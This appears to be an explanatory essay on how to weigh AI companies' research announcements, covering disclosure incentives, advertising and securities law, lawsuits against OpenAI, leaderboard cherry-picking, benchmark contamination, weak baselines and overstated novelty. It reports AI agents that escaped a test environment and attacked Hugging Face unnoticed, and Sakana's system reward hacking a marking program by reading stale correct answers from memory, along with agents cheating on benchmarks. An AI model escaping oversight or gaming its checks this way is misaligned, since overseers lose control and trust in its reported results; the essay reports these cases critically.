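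The objection is also right that a company's interest can make its claim nearly worthless as evidence but doesn't make the claim evidence for the opposite. Even with 20 hidden attempts, the reader's belief rose from 10% to 15%. Someone who decides that a result is false because an AI company announced it has committed the fallacy. Belief may reasonably fall if the company is silent about something it could easily have supplied, because the silence, unlike the interest, is evidence against the claim.

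A report that hurts the company making it usually deserves extra weight. Anthropic, for example, had little to gain by inventing its finding that engineers who used AI help learned less about a programming library.

### Reputation, advertising rules and investors

Grossman and Milgrom assumed that sellers can't lie, but real companies can, so readers have to ask what a company stands to lose by lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as two ends of a continuum, and the potential loss from a false claim helps determine where a real announcement falls between them. A company that cared only about money would compare the gain from a false claim with the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it. If the claim would bring in $10 million and the chance of exposure were 5%, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million to deter it.

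Damage to reputation is the most common penalty for misleading claims, but it deters some claims more than others. A customer who buys a coding assistant finds out within days whether it writes decent code, and can cancel, but few customers will learn that an announced discovery was the one success in 20 attempts. A company about to sell shares may also care more about this month's share price than about its reputation in three years.

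The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces advertising rules, requires a company to have a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim about its product before it publishes the advertisement (FTC 1984). If an advertisement uses a phrase like "studies show", the company must have at least the evidence that the phrase implies. For other claims, the FTC considers the type of claim and product, the harm a false claim would do, the benefits of a true one, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts consider reasonable. A company that makes a claim without evidence breaks the law even if the claim later proves true, although the FTC may then decide not to prosecute. The FTC's guide for businesses lists performance and safety among the things about a product that matter to buyers.

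This rule also strengthens the disclosure argument. If a company advertises that its model outperforms human analysts, it must already have evidence, so a reader who can't find any has more reason to ask why. But she can infer very little from the lack of a public investigation, because the FTC asks companies for their evidence in private and rarely announces an inquiry before it is finished. The policy covers claims about the item on sale, but it is less clear how far it applies to a blog post about a scientific discovery with a link to the product at the bottom.

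Investors have stronger protection. US securities law forbids materially false statements and also half-truths, which are true statements that mislead because of what they omit. But a company is often safe if it says nothing. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over an omission that doesn't make any statement misleading. The law is stricter for a prospectus, and investors who sue a company over a false statement in one generally don't have to prove that it meant to deceive them. So a research claim deserves somewhat more belief in a prospectus than at a product launch.

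### The 2026 suits against OpenAI

States have begun to test whether consumer protection law can punish AI companies for how they describe their products. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 for deceptive and unfair trade practices. The state quotes OpenAI's assurances that safety is core to its mission, and complains that advertisements in which ChatGPT helps to run a 2,000-acre farm don't mention that ChatGPT can be wrong. It also quotes OpenAI's July 2025 research claim that its ChatGPT agent surpassed human performance "by a significant margin" on realistic data science tasks.

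Florida's lawyers are an interested party too, and their evidence needs the same care. To show that ChatGPT is unreliable, they cite a study in which AI chatbots from several companies made errors on about 45% of questions about world events. The study may well undermine advertisements that present ChatGPT as reliable about everything, but it doesn't contradict a test result on data science.

Eight more states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they shouldn't count as eight independent judgments. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about products that were harmful, especially to children. The states also say OpenAI broke a pledge to spend a larger share of its computing power on safety research. A pledge like that is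 worth little as evidence unless the company publishes figures that let outsiders check it.

In response to the lawsuits, OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Fortune notes that all the incidents in the suits may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections. The states say it is far from clear that this version is safer.

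California's suit followed in November, and Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that it also accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims. The suit comes closest to a dispute about research because it concerns how OpenAI ran its own experiments. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public of strict control and constant oversight during such tests. OpenAI has said that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Outsiders couldn't have checked the assurance, and if the state is right, OpenAI's own monitoring was too weak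 to support it.

No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. The eight states want court orders changing how ChatGPT works, as well as civil penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per violation. One such penalty would be trivial for a company that the state values at over $850 billion, but if the court counted each user as a separate violation, a million users could bring the total to $10 billion. A suit can also be expensive before any verdict. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* points out that OpenAI would have to describe the case to investors if it sold shares to the public.

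### When the advertisement is a scientific article

US courts have been much more reluctant to punish scientific conclusions, even when the company that paid for the study uses it to sell something. The leading case concerns surfactants, substances that help premature babies breathe. Chiesi, a drug company that sells a surfactant called Curosurf, hired a firm to build a database comparing Curosurf with competing products. Doctors who had worked as consultants for Chiesi then presented the findings. At one conference in 2007 they reported that babies given Curosurf had a 20% lower death rate, and at another that the babies' hospital stays were 15% shorter.

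In 2011 the doctors published a journal article that included the deaths but left out the hospital stays. It linked a competing product, Infasurf, to a 49.6% greater likelihood of death. Chiesi and its US distributor, Cornerstone, promoted the article in a press release and marketing materials. ONY, the maker of Infasurf, sued for false advertising, arguing that the missing figures would have shown that the babies given Curosurf were healthier to begin with.

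ONY lost its lawsuit. In *ONY, Inc. v. Cornerstone Therapeutics, Inc.* (2013), a federal appeals court in New York held, in an opinion by Judge Lynch, that a scientific conclusion can't be false advertising if it rests on honest data, the authors describe their data and methods accurately, and scientists genuinely disagree about the subject. Other specialists can then judge the conclusion better than a court can. The companies were also free to promote the article, because ONY never said that they had misstated its conclusions. Lynch noted that a case about distorted findings would have been harder.

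The court dismissed the suit at an early stage, when judges assume that the facts the plaintiff alleges are true, and held that ONY would lose even so. It did not find that Curosurf saves more lives. The judges evidently thought it reasonable to consider the source of a claim. Lynch gave weight to the article's disclosure of its authors' ties to Chiesi because it warned a reasonable reader that those ties might have influenced the conclusions.

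Lawyers disagreed about how broadly the ruling applied. A legal blog post, *Disputed scientific conclusions not actionable under Lanham Act* (2013), asked whether it was a major ruling or covered only claims made to specialists. CCBJ's *Second Circuit holds controverted scientific article non-actionable opinion* called the holding limited and cited a similar decision from 1994. Morrison, in *Fifth Circuit Clarifies the Law on False Advertising Involving “Scientific Debates”*, thought the central holding was sound but worded so broadly that it could cause problems. In 2014 another federal appeals court, in *Eastman Chemical v. PlastiPure*, upheld a verdict against companies that had made disputed scientific claims about a competitor's plastic in a sales brochure. The court saw no reason to protect a commercial advertisement merely because scientists were debating the subject.

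Under these rulings, an AI company seems to have the most protection when it publishes a careful paper with its data and methods, and when its announcement reports the paper accurately. It has less if the announcement exaggerates the paper or if the claim appears only in advertising.

Even an accurate paper can leave out something a reader needs. ONY's whole complaint was about missing figures. Lynch also quoted a 1996 securities ruling that companies need not report only the best possible studies. A company takes a legal risk if it invents a success, but it can often legally leave out how many attempts it made.

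## How a reported score can mislead

To report a score, a company has to choose a version of the model, a set of questions, a way of marking the answers and an older method for comparison. A mistake or a self-serving choice at any of these points can make the score misleading, even if nobody lies.

### Picking the best of many runs

Every test score contains some luck. If a company tests the same model twice, with different questions or different judges, it will get slightly different scores. The standard error measures how far a score typically is from the one an endlessly long test would give.

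Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions of a model and publishes only the highest score. Each version has about a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard errors too high. The chance that none of them does is 0.977 to the 27th power, or about 54%, which leaves about a 46% chance that at least one does. On average, the published score is about two standard errors too high.

The number 27 comes from a real case involving Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model. A model that leads another by 10 points should win about 51% of the votes between them, and one that leads by 100 points about 64%.

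Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected sample contests from Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025. They counted 27 unreleased models that Meta was testing before it launched Llama 4, and 10 from Google. The companies could see how each version performed without having to publish the results. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which sells competing models and had its own on the leaderboard.

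The team tested how much luck affects scores by submitting two copies of one model without telling the site they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models landed between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 if these are the usual 95% margins. Arena correctly replied that the margins overlap, so the gap is ordinary statistical noise, but a company that can choose which score to publish will still publish the higher one.

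The two sides disagreed much more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their figures are inconsistent. Their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected in *Feedback on Figure 7* that Singh and colleagues had themselves chosen both the simulation's method and its spread of scores, and that the spread determined the result. Arena ran a simulation based on real votes and got a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The simple calculation gives the same gain if the standard error is 5 points.

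| Equally good versions tested | How much too high the best one scores, on average | In points, if the standard error is 5 | In points, if it is 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 standard errors | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 6 | 13 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 10 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 25 |

Arena seems to be right that luck alone adds at most 10 or 20 points, not 100. The gain also shrinks after release, because new votes on the chosen version gradually outweigh the earlier lucky ones.

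Arena also argued that the versions usually aren't equally good, and that helping a company find its best one is part of a benchmark's job. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, and some of that gap may have been real. But a version that is really better at winning votes on Arena may not be better at anything else. The programmer Simon Willison said the unpublished scores would help outsiders see how well a company is doing at building useful models.

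For the launch of Llama 4, Meta tailored a model to win votes. In *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta credited a score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version" of its Maverick model. The Maverick that people could download was a different model. The experimental version entered the leaderboard in second place, according to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena's operators said "Meta should have made it clearer" that it had customised this version to please human judges. They also released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which it gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). They said they would test the downloadable Maverick separately.

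Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* reports that Yann LeCun later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was then leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to start his own company. Meta had disclosed the experimental version, but only in half a sentence.

Arena has since changed its rules. Its policy in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, gives a privately tested model only a preliminary score until enough people have voted on it after its release. This removes most of the effect of luck on the score. Companies may still test several versions and keep the other scores private, which makes a claim based on the published score weaker evidence. Readers of a leaderboard should therefore ask how many versions the company tested and whether it sells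 the version that was scored.

### Contamination

A company can also raise a score by training its model on questions like the ones in the test. Singh and colleagues trained one version of a model with no Arena data and another on a mixture that was 70% Arena data. The win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions in the style of Arena, was 23.5% for the first version and 49.9% for the second, but the second gained little on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the experiment doesn't show how much the same training would help on Arena itself.

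A more serious problem is contamination, where the test's questions or answers are in the training data. The model may then be repeating a solution from that data instead of working one out. Contamination can easily happen by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of public text and code, and many benchmarks come from the same sources.

SWE-bench Verified is the clearest recent case of a score that can mislead. It contains 500 programming problems from 12 public software projects. A model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and hidden tests then check the change. OpenAI put this version of SWE-bench together in 2024, and AI companies routinely reported their scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting its scores in February 2026.

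OpenAI first became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that staff considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the problem description didn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned the setting anyway, along with the software version that introduced it, so the model had evidently seen the release notes.

The company then looked for memorised answers systematically. It gave GPT-5 the description, the official fix and the tests for each problem. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to get a target model to reproduce what it had memorised, and could change its approach. Another model judged how much new detail each reply contained. For the strongest examples, a second check made sure that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away in its questions.

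OpenAI tested one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google for memorisation, and found that all three had memorised at least some of the material. The OpenAI model reproduced one official fix from a short hint. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a fix, including the line numbers, from little more than the problem's identification number.

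This method can show that a model has seen an answer, but not how much that raised its score, because the model might have solved the problem anyway. A model that can't recite an answer may still have learned something useful from it, so finding no recited answers doesn't prove that the benchmark was absent from the training data. Another common check is to compare a model's scores on questions published before and after its training data ends.

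The audit also found faulty tests, which gives a rough way to spot a suspicious score. Engineers examined 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed and found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). A model that solved every problem in the set except those would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. A score well above 84% might therefore reflect the model's memory more than its programming ability.

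Benchmark makers can reduce contamination by putting questions behind a password or adding a marker that lets developers filter them out of training data. They can also keep the questions secret, but this helps only if the company being tested can't see them. That became an issue with FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI had funded. OpenAI recommended that companies switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer coding benchmark. Its search found some memorised material there too, but much less, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation five months later because of faulty tasks, not contamination.

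If a benchmark's answers have been online for years, a reader should ask whether anyone has tested how many of them the model remembers and how well it does on questions written after its training.

### Weak baselines

A new method can look impressive because somebody set up the old one badly. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether this happened with Google's method for laying out computer chips.

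A chip contains large blocks, such as memory, and their positions affect how much wire the chip needs, how fast it runs and how much power it uses. Engineers may spend weeks arranging these blocks. Google's method, now called AlphaChip, uses reinforcement learning. A program places the blocks one at a time, receives a score for the finished layout, and gradually learns to get better scores. The score is a quick estimate called the proxy cost, which combines wire length with how crowded the layout is, so a lower score is better.

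In the preprint *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Google's researchers compared their method for laying out chips with human engineers, an academic program called RePlAce, and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing, a much older technique, starts with some layout and makes random changes, keeping those that help. Early on it also keeps some that hurt, so that it doesn't get stuck with a mediocre layout. *Nature* published the work in June 2021. The researchers wrote that in under six hours their method produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics", and they reported better results than RePlAce and simulated annealing.

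Simulated annealing has many settings, so one team's version can be much stronger than another's. In 2022, researchers at Google claimed in a separate study that a properly built version beat the *Nature* method. University researchers then tried to reproduce the work with the code Google had released, and presented their first results in 2023. They have kept revising their study, and *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) now covers events up to November 2025.

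In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Google researchers Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) rejected the first replication, arguing that the critics hadn't run the method as *Nature* described it. They said the critics had left out pre-training, in which the program first practises on other chip layouts. The critics had also used half as many graphics chips and a twentieth as many of the processes that gather experience for training, stopped training too early, and tested the method on designs unlike modern chips. Goldie and colleagues added that Google's parent company, Alphabet, used AlphaChip for its own advanced chips and that outside chipmakers had built on it.

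The critics' comparison would have had the same fault they saw in Google's if they had run AlphaChip badly, so they ran it again. This time they used the pre-trained version Google had released in August 2024, allowed twice the training suggested in Google's instructions, and added designs for a more modern manufacturing process. They also raised the number of experience-gathering processes from 26 to 256. Google had used 512, but it suggests in its documentation that the extra ones only save time.

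The critics also improved their simulated annealing, so a baseline can evidently get much better when somebody works on it. The new version runs 80 copies of the search in parallel and pauses them at intervals, when the best 8 layouts replace the rest. It lowered the proxy cost by up to 26% compared with the critics' earlier version, using a quarter of the computing.

Cheng and colleagues compared the methods in nine cases, each a chip design combined with a manufacturing process. Simulated annealing got the lowest proxy cost in six cases and AlphaChip in three. The pre-trained AlphaChip used more wire than simulated annealing in seven of the nine cases but did better on one measure of timing in six. On the larger designs, human engineers beat it in five of six cases. AlphaChip also needed far more computing. On one design it used about 21,500 processor-hours, while simulated annealing used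 about 900.

The new tests answer most of Google's objections. The complaint about pre-training was already questionable, because Google had written in its own 2022 notes that training without it had matched or beaten the published results. But the timing figures show that AlphaChip has strengths. Google's use of it is also evidence that the layouts are good enough to manufacture, but not that they are better than another method would have produced. Neither side is neutral, since Google's researchers are defending their own invention, and Cheng and Kahng had helped write RePlAce, one of the programs Google said it had beaten.

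In 2024, *Nature* published an addendum in which Google's researchers clarified their methods and results without changing the paper's conclusions. According to Cheng and colleagues, neither the paper's data nor its code was fully available in November 2025. For example, outsiders can run the official program that calculates the proxy cost but can't read its source code, so the critics had to reconstruct it. They still regard Google's claims about pre-training and very large designs as unconfirmed. The title of a later paper by other researchers, *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026), suggests that they don't consider the problem solved either.

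When a company announces that its AI has beaten an older method, readers should ask who set up the older method and whether they worked as hard on it as on the new one.

### Faulty scoring

Many benchmarks use a program to mark answers, and a model may find a way to score well without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. In February 2025 it misled Sakana AI, a Japanese startup.

Sakana built a system that writes kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. It claimed that these kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code written with PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. But in Sakana's own figures, the median kernel ran only 1.52 times as fast as before, even among the 186 of 250 test tasks that the system improved.

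Outsiders soon ran the kernels themselves, and one found that Sakana's code made a task three times slower. Lucas Beyer, who worked at OpenAI, found a subtle mistake in the code. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*, he also noticed that Sakana had timed the code twice and got "wildly different results", which he said "should make them stop and think". It hardly matters that Beyer worked for a competitor, because anyone can run the same code.

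Sakana then admitted that its system had found a weakness in the marking program's use of memory, which in some cases let it avoid the check for correct answers. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a trick of this kind. The submitted kernel does nothing, so it runs extremely fast. The marking program still marks it as correct, because it reads the kernel's answer from a part of memory that holds the correct answer from an earlier calculation.

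Sakana apologised, repaired the marking program and said it would revise its paper, all within days of the announcement. The error came out quickly because Sakana had released its best kernels, along with a larger set of all those the system had found, and anyone with a suitable graphics chip could time them. The critics of Google's chip method, by contrast, spent years reconstructing missing pieces. The fact that Sakana's error came out sooner doesn't show that its work was less reliable than Google's, since outsiders may never find the same error at a company that publishes nothing.

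Weak marking is common. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks that test how well AI agents use a computer's command line. Leading models could cheat on 323 of them, or 16%, when given only the task description. This figure doesn't show how much of any published score came from cheating.

Marking can also be too strict. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that 35.5% of the 138 problems it examined had tests that rejected correct solutions over details nobody had asked for. One problem required a new function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. Errors like this lower scores, but they also give contaminated models an advantage, because a model that has memorised the official fix can reproduce the required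 name.

The replacement benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, had similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks were broken. An automated review with a human check found 200 faulty tasks out of 731, and a separate review by experienced engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict, and others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark on 8 July 2026, the same week it released a new model, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

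The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, at least 10 percentage points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks. The model may have passed those by guessing what the tests required, reproducing a memorized fix or submitting an incomplete one. Broken tasks can't explain the whole rise, so the models did improve, but a difference of two or three points between competitors is weak evidence that one is better.

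A surprisingly high score should therefore make a reader ask whether outsiders can see the model's actual answers and mark them again.

### Reading too much into a score

A score can be free of all these faults and still not support the headline. Testers can't measure something as broad as "coding ability" directly, so they have to use a narrower task in its place. Measurement specialists call a test valid if it measures what people use it to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that people who evaluate AI have paid little attention to validity.

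*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) uses a framework from the social sciences that separates four levels. The first is the background concept, a broad idea that may mean different things to different people. Researchers then need a systematised concept, a precise statement of what they will count. From this they build a measurement instrument, such as a set of questions with a marking program, and use it to produce the individual measurements.

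For SWE-bench Verified, the background concept is skill at software engineering. A reasonable systematised concept would be the ability to fix reported bugs in established Python projects. The instrument is the 500 problems with their hidden tests, and each pass or fail is a measurement. Wallach and colleagues observe that AI researchers often jump straight from the background concept to the instrument. If nobody has written down what a test is supposed to measure, it is hard to say what it leaves out. SWE-bench Verified leaves out deciding what to build, discussing it with colleagues and working in other programming languages.

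Each step can go wrong separately. The precise definition may cover too little of the broad idea. The questions may not match the definition, as when a test requires a particular function name. The measurements may be wrong, as they were when Sakana's marking program accepted answers it hadn't properly checked. A headline claim of better software engineering depends on all the steps having worked.

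The chip dispute includes a good example of an instrument that fails to track what people care about. Chipmakers want chips with short wires and signals that arrive on time. AlphaChip and simulated annealing both aim for a low proxy cost, because it is much quicker to calculate. Cheng and colleagues also put each finished layout through commercial design software to see how it would perform. These are their results for BlackParrot, a processor design, with an older manufacturing process:

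| Method | Proxy cost (lower is better) | Wire needed, compared with the human layout | Total timing shortfall, in nanoseconds (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.88 | 12% more | 3,013 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.97 | 28% more | 1,487 |
| Commercial program | 1.02 | 11% less | 356 |
| AlphaChip, no pre-training | 1.06 | 84% more | 1,203 |
| RePlAce | 1.15 | 4% more | 868 |
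| Human engineers | 1.26 | – | 322 |

The human engineers' layout had the highest proxy cost but the best timing, while simulated annealing's had the lowest proxy cost but by far the worst timing. With that manufacturing process, the layout with the lowest proxy cost didn't have the best timing in any of the three designs tested. So a win on proxy cost wouldn't show that AlphaChip makes better chips, and the critics' finding that simulated annealing won on proxy cost in six cases out of nine doesn't show that simulated annealing does. The critics' comparisons of wire, timing and power are much better evidence.

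Arena has a similar limitation. It measures which answer a visitor prefers, and it may do that quite accurately; voters may have liked the chatty version of Maverick as much as its score implied. But a visitor who votes after a quick read usually hasn't checked the facts or run the code, so a high score is good evidence that people like a model's answers but weaker evidence that the answers are right.

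Companies often want to claim something even further from the test, such as that customers will get more work done. *Measurement Without Validity* cites research by Meimandi and colleagues, who found that tests of AI agents systematically fail to support the productivity claims based on them. In the METR trial of early 2025, developers worked more slowly with AI tools, although the models behind those tools scored well on coding benchmarks at the time. The benchmarks may have accurately measured how well the models fixed the bugs in the tests, but they didn't measure how long an expert takes to explain a task to a model and check the result.

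A company can support a broader claim by showing that benchmark scores predict results outside the benchmark. If models with higher scores also save developers more time in randomised trials, the score is a reasonable guide to time saved, at least for similar developers and work. Without such evidence, a reader should ask whether anybody tested the claim in the headline or only measured something easier.

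## How announcements describe novelty, credit and importance

A company can report a result correctly and still claim too much for it. It may describe the result as newer than it is, give the model credit for work that people did, or hint at uses that nobody has tested. A reader can often find these overstatements by comparing the announcement with the paper or technical report behind it, but repeating the experiment won't expose them.

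### Exaggeration in university press releases

Universities have also exaggerated research in their announcements. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), the psychologist Petroc Sumner and his colleagues examined 462 press releases about health research from 20 leading British universities, along with the journal articles behind them and 668 news stories about the same research.

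The team scored the statements in all three on the same scales. The scale for cause and effect runs from a correlation ("people who eat nuts have fewer heart attacks") through a hedged claim ("nuts may prevent heart attacks") to an unhedged one ("nuts prevent heart attacks"). A press release counted as exaggerated if its claim was higher on the scale than the article's.

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the release had it | News stories with it, if the release didn't |
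|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers than in the article | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A stronger claim about cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from research on animals | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Sumner's team did an observational study, so they can't prove that the releases misled reporters. Still, news stories were several times as likely to exaggerate when the university's press release had done so first. Scientists share the blame with their press offices, because they usually help write the releases or approve them. The team found little evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage.

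The study measured everything against the journal article, so it would have missed any exaggeration in the article itself. Nobody seems to have made a similar count for AI companies, so the three cases below can show how AI companies exaggerate, but not whether they do it more often than universities.

### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed more than a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Manchester, runs a website that marks each one as open or solved.

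In October 2025 Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, wrote that he and a colleague had used GPT-5 to find solutions to ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open". The model had found them in published papers that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website listing the problems, hadn't come across. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for science, shared the news in a post that said GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

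A few changed words made a literature search sound like ten mathematical discoveries. Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that "open" on his website means only that he doesn't personally know of a solution. Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, another OpenAI researcher, agreed that the model had only found existing solutions but argued that this was valuable because searching the literature is hard.

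Bubeck had a point, because two mathematicians may describe the same idea in such different terms that neither would find the other's paper with an ordinary search. A tool that connects them can save months of work. The result was sound and useful, but Weil's claim that it was new was false.

AI has since solved Erdős problems that really were open. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI had solved problem 728 more or less by itself. He added that the result wasn't in the literature as far as anyone knew, though people had found similar results with similar proofs. Tao described the novelty well because he told readers both what people had looked for and what they had found.

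In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a much more famous Erdős conjecture, about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Bloom and three colleagues soon built on that work in a paper about a different conjecture. Three more problems, numbers 146, 180 and 183, were resolved in August.

The October embarrassment showed only that Weil had made a false claim about ten particular problems. It was no evidence about what the next model would do with others, and anyone who took it as proof that AI couldn't do original mathematics was wrong within months.

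### Ten advances in mathematics

The three August solutions came from OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. An internal version of Astra, the company's next major model, produced all ten results, and each came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The theorems are correct, but people argued afterward about how much of them was new.

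OpenAI introduced its latest math results as answers to problems that had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Mathematicians who read the 250-page paper soon objected, and Howlett reported their complaints on 6 August in the *Scientific American* article *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

One complaint concerned sphere packing, the question of how tightly balls of equal size can fill a space. Astra had lowered the proven upper limit on this density in spaces with a thousand or more dimensions. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University said that the proof depended on an argument he and a collaborator had published in 2016, and that OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. He said this was in effect plagiarism and pointed to research misconduct.

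The other complaint was about group theory, which studies sets of objects that combine according to fixed rules. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic, which roughly means that simpler groups can approximate it well. Astra constructed a group that isn't. The key step in the construction combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019, and Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge argued that these papers showed people had been making progress all along.

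Miller and Fournier-Facio criticized different documents. Miller said the paper lacked a citation it needed. Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit earlier ideas in the paper, and he blamed the announcement, which he attributed to a "big PR machine". A reader could have noticed the group theory problem by comparing the paper with the announcement, but not the missing citation, because neither document included it.

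Most readers would take OpenAI's sentence to mean that mathematicians were stuck, but in these two areas they had recently published ideas that Astra's proofs used. OpenAI could have defended its claim of no progress on "the main result" on a narrow reading, because the general limit on sphere packing had not improved since 1978, according to 智东西's *OpenAI官宣下一代模型Astra！取得10大未解难题突破，附249页论文* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI changed the sentence within days, and Howlett considered the new version more accurate.

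Misconduct is harder to prove than a false claim of novelty because, under the US government's definition, someone must have acted knowingly, intentionally or recklessly. A language model can reproduce an argument from a paper in its training data without indicating its source, and the people who prepare the manuscript may not recognise it. That would explain a missing citation but not excuse it, because the people publishing the proof can still search the literature before they announce it. OpenAI said it took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs, which Lean can check, but Lean can't check whether a paper cites the right people.

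The results can still be important even though they draw on earlier papers. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote both papers behind the group theory proof, called the new argument "creative and at the same time elementary". According to another Chinese report, 新智元's *突发！OpenAI下一代AI攻克10项菲尔兹奖级难题* (2026), Bloom thought this result mattered more than the one on unit distances.

That report's headline went much further, calling all ten problems worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. OpenAI had written only that all ten were of substantial interest to specialists and that several were of broad interest across mathematics. The article's evidence was a remark by Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 that any of the ten would deserve the medal, and a comment from a mathematician with a Caltech doctorate who seems to have meant only the group theory result. When two AI models graded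 the ten more formally, they rated most of them a "major advance" and only the group theory result a "breakthrough". Here the press exaggerated on its own, as it did in 10% to 18% of the stories in Sumner's study.

OpenAI wrote that the tokens needed to find the ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at its standard rates. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and companies charge by the token.) This figure covers only the ten successes that OpenAI selected, and its researcher Noam Brown said that the company had tried other problems too. If it had tried 100 problems at $200 each, it would have spent $20,000, or $2,000 for each solution instead of $200. OpenAI didn't give the number of attempts in August. For its much larger release in October, it tried about 4,000 problems and got 372 results, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) in *On mass-produced math*.

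### An enzyme system in viruses

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new system in the DNA of phages, viruses that infect bacteria. The system is built around a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The enzyme's gene is next to a partner gene and an array, a row of evenly spaced repeats about 200 DNA letters long. Anthropic calls the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

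The array attracted attention because it resembles CRISPR. Bacteria with CRISPR keep short pieces of viral DNA between repeats, and use RNA copies of them to guide an enzyme that cuts matching DNA. Biologists turned this defence into a tool for editing genes. ART lacks the *cas* genes that normally accompany a CRISPR array.

In *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. Agents running Claude Mythos 5 then worked for 21.5 hours in 949 sessions. One agent planned and carried out each task while another reviewed it. The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read.

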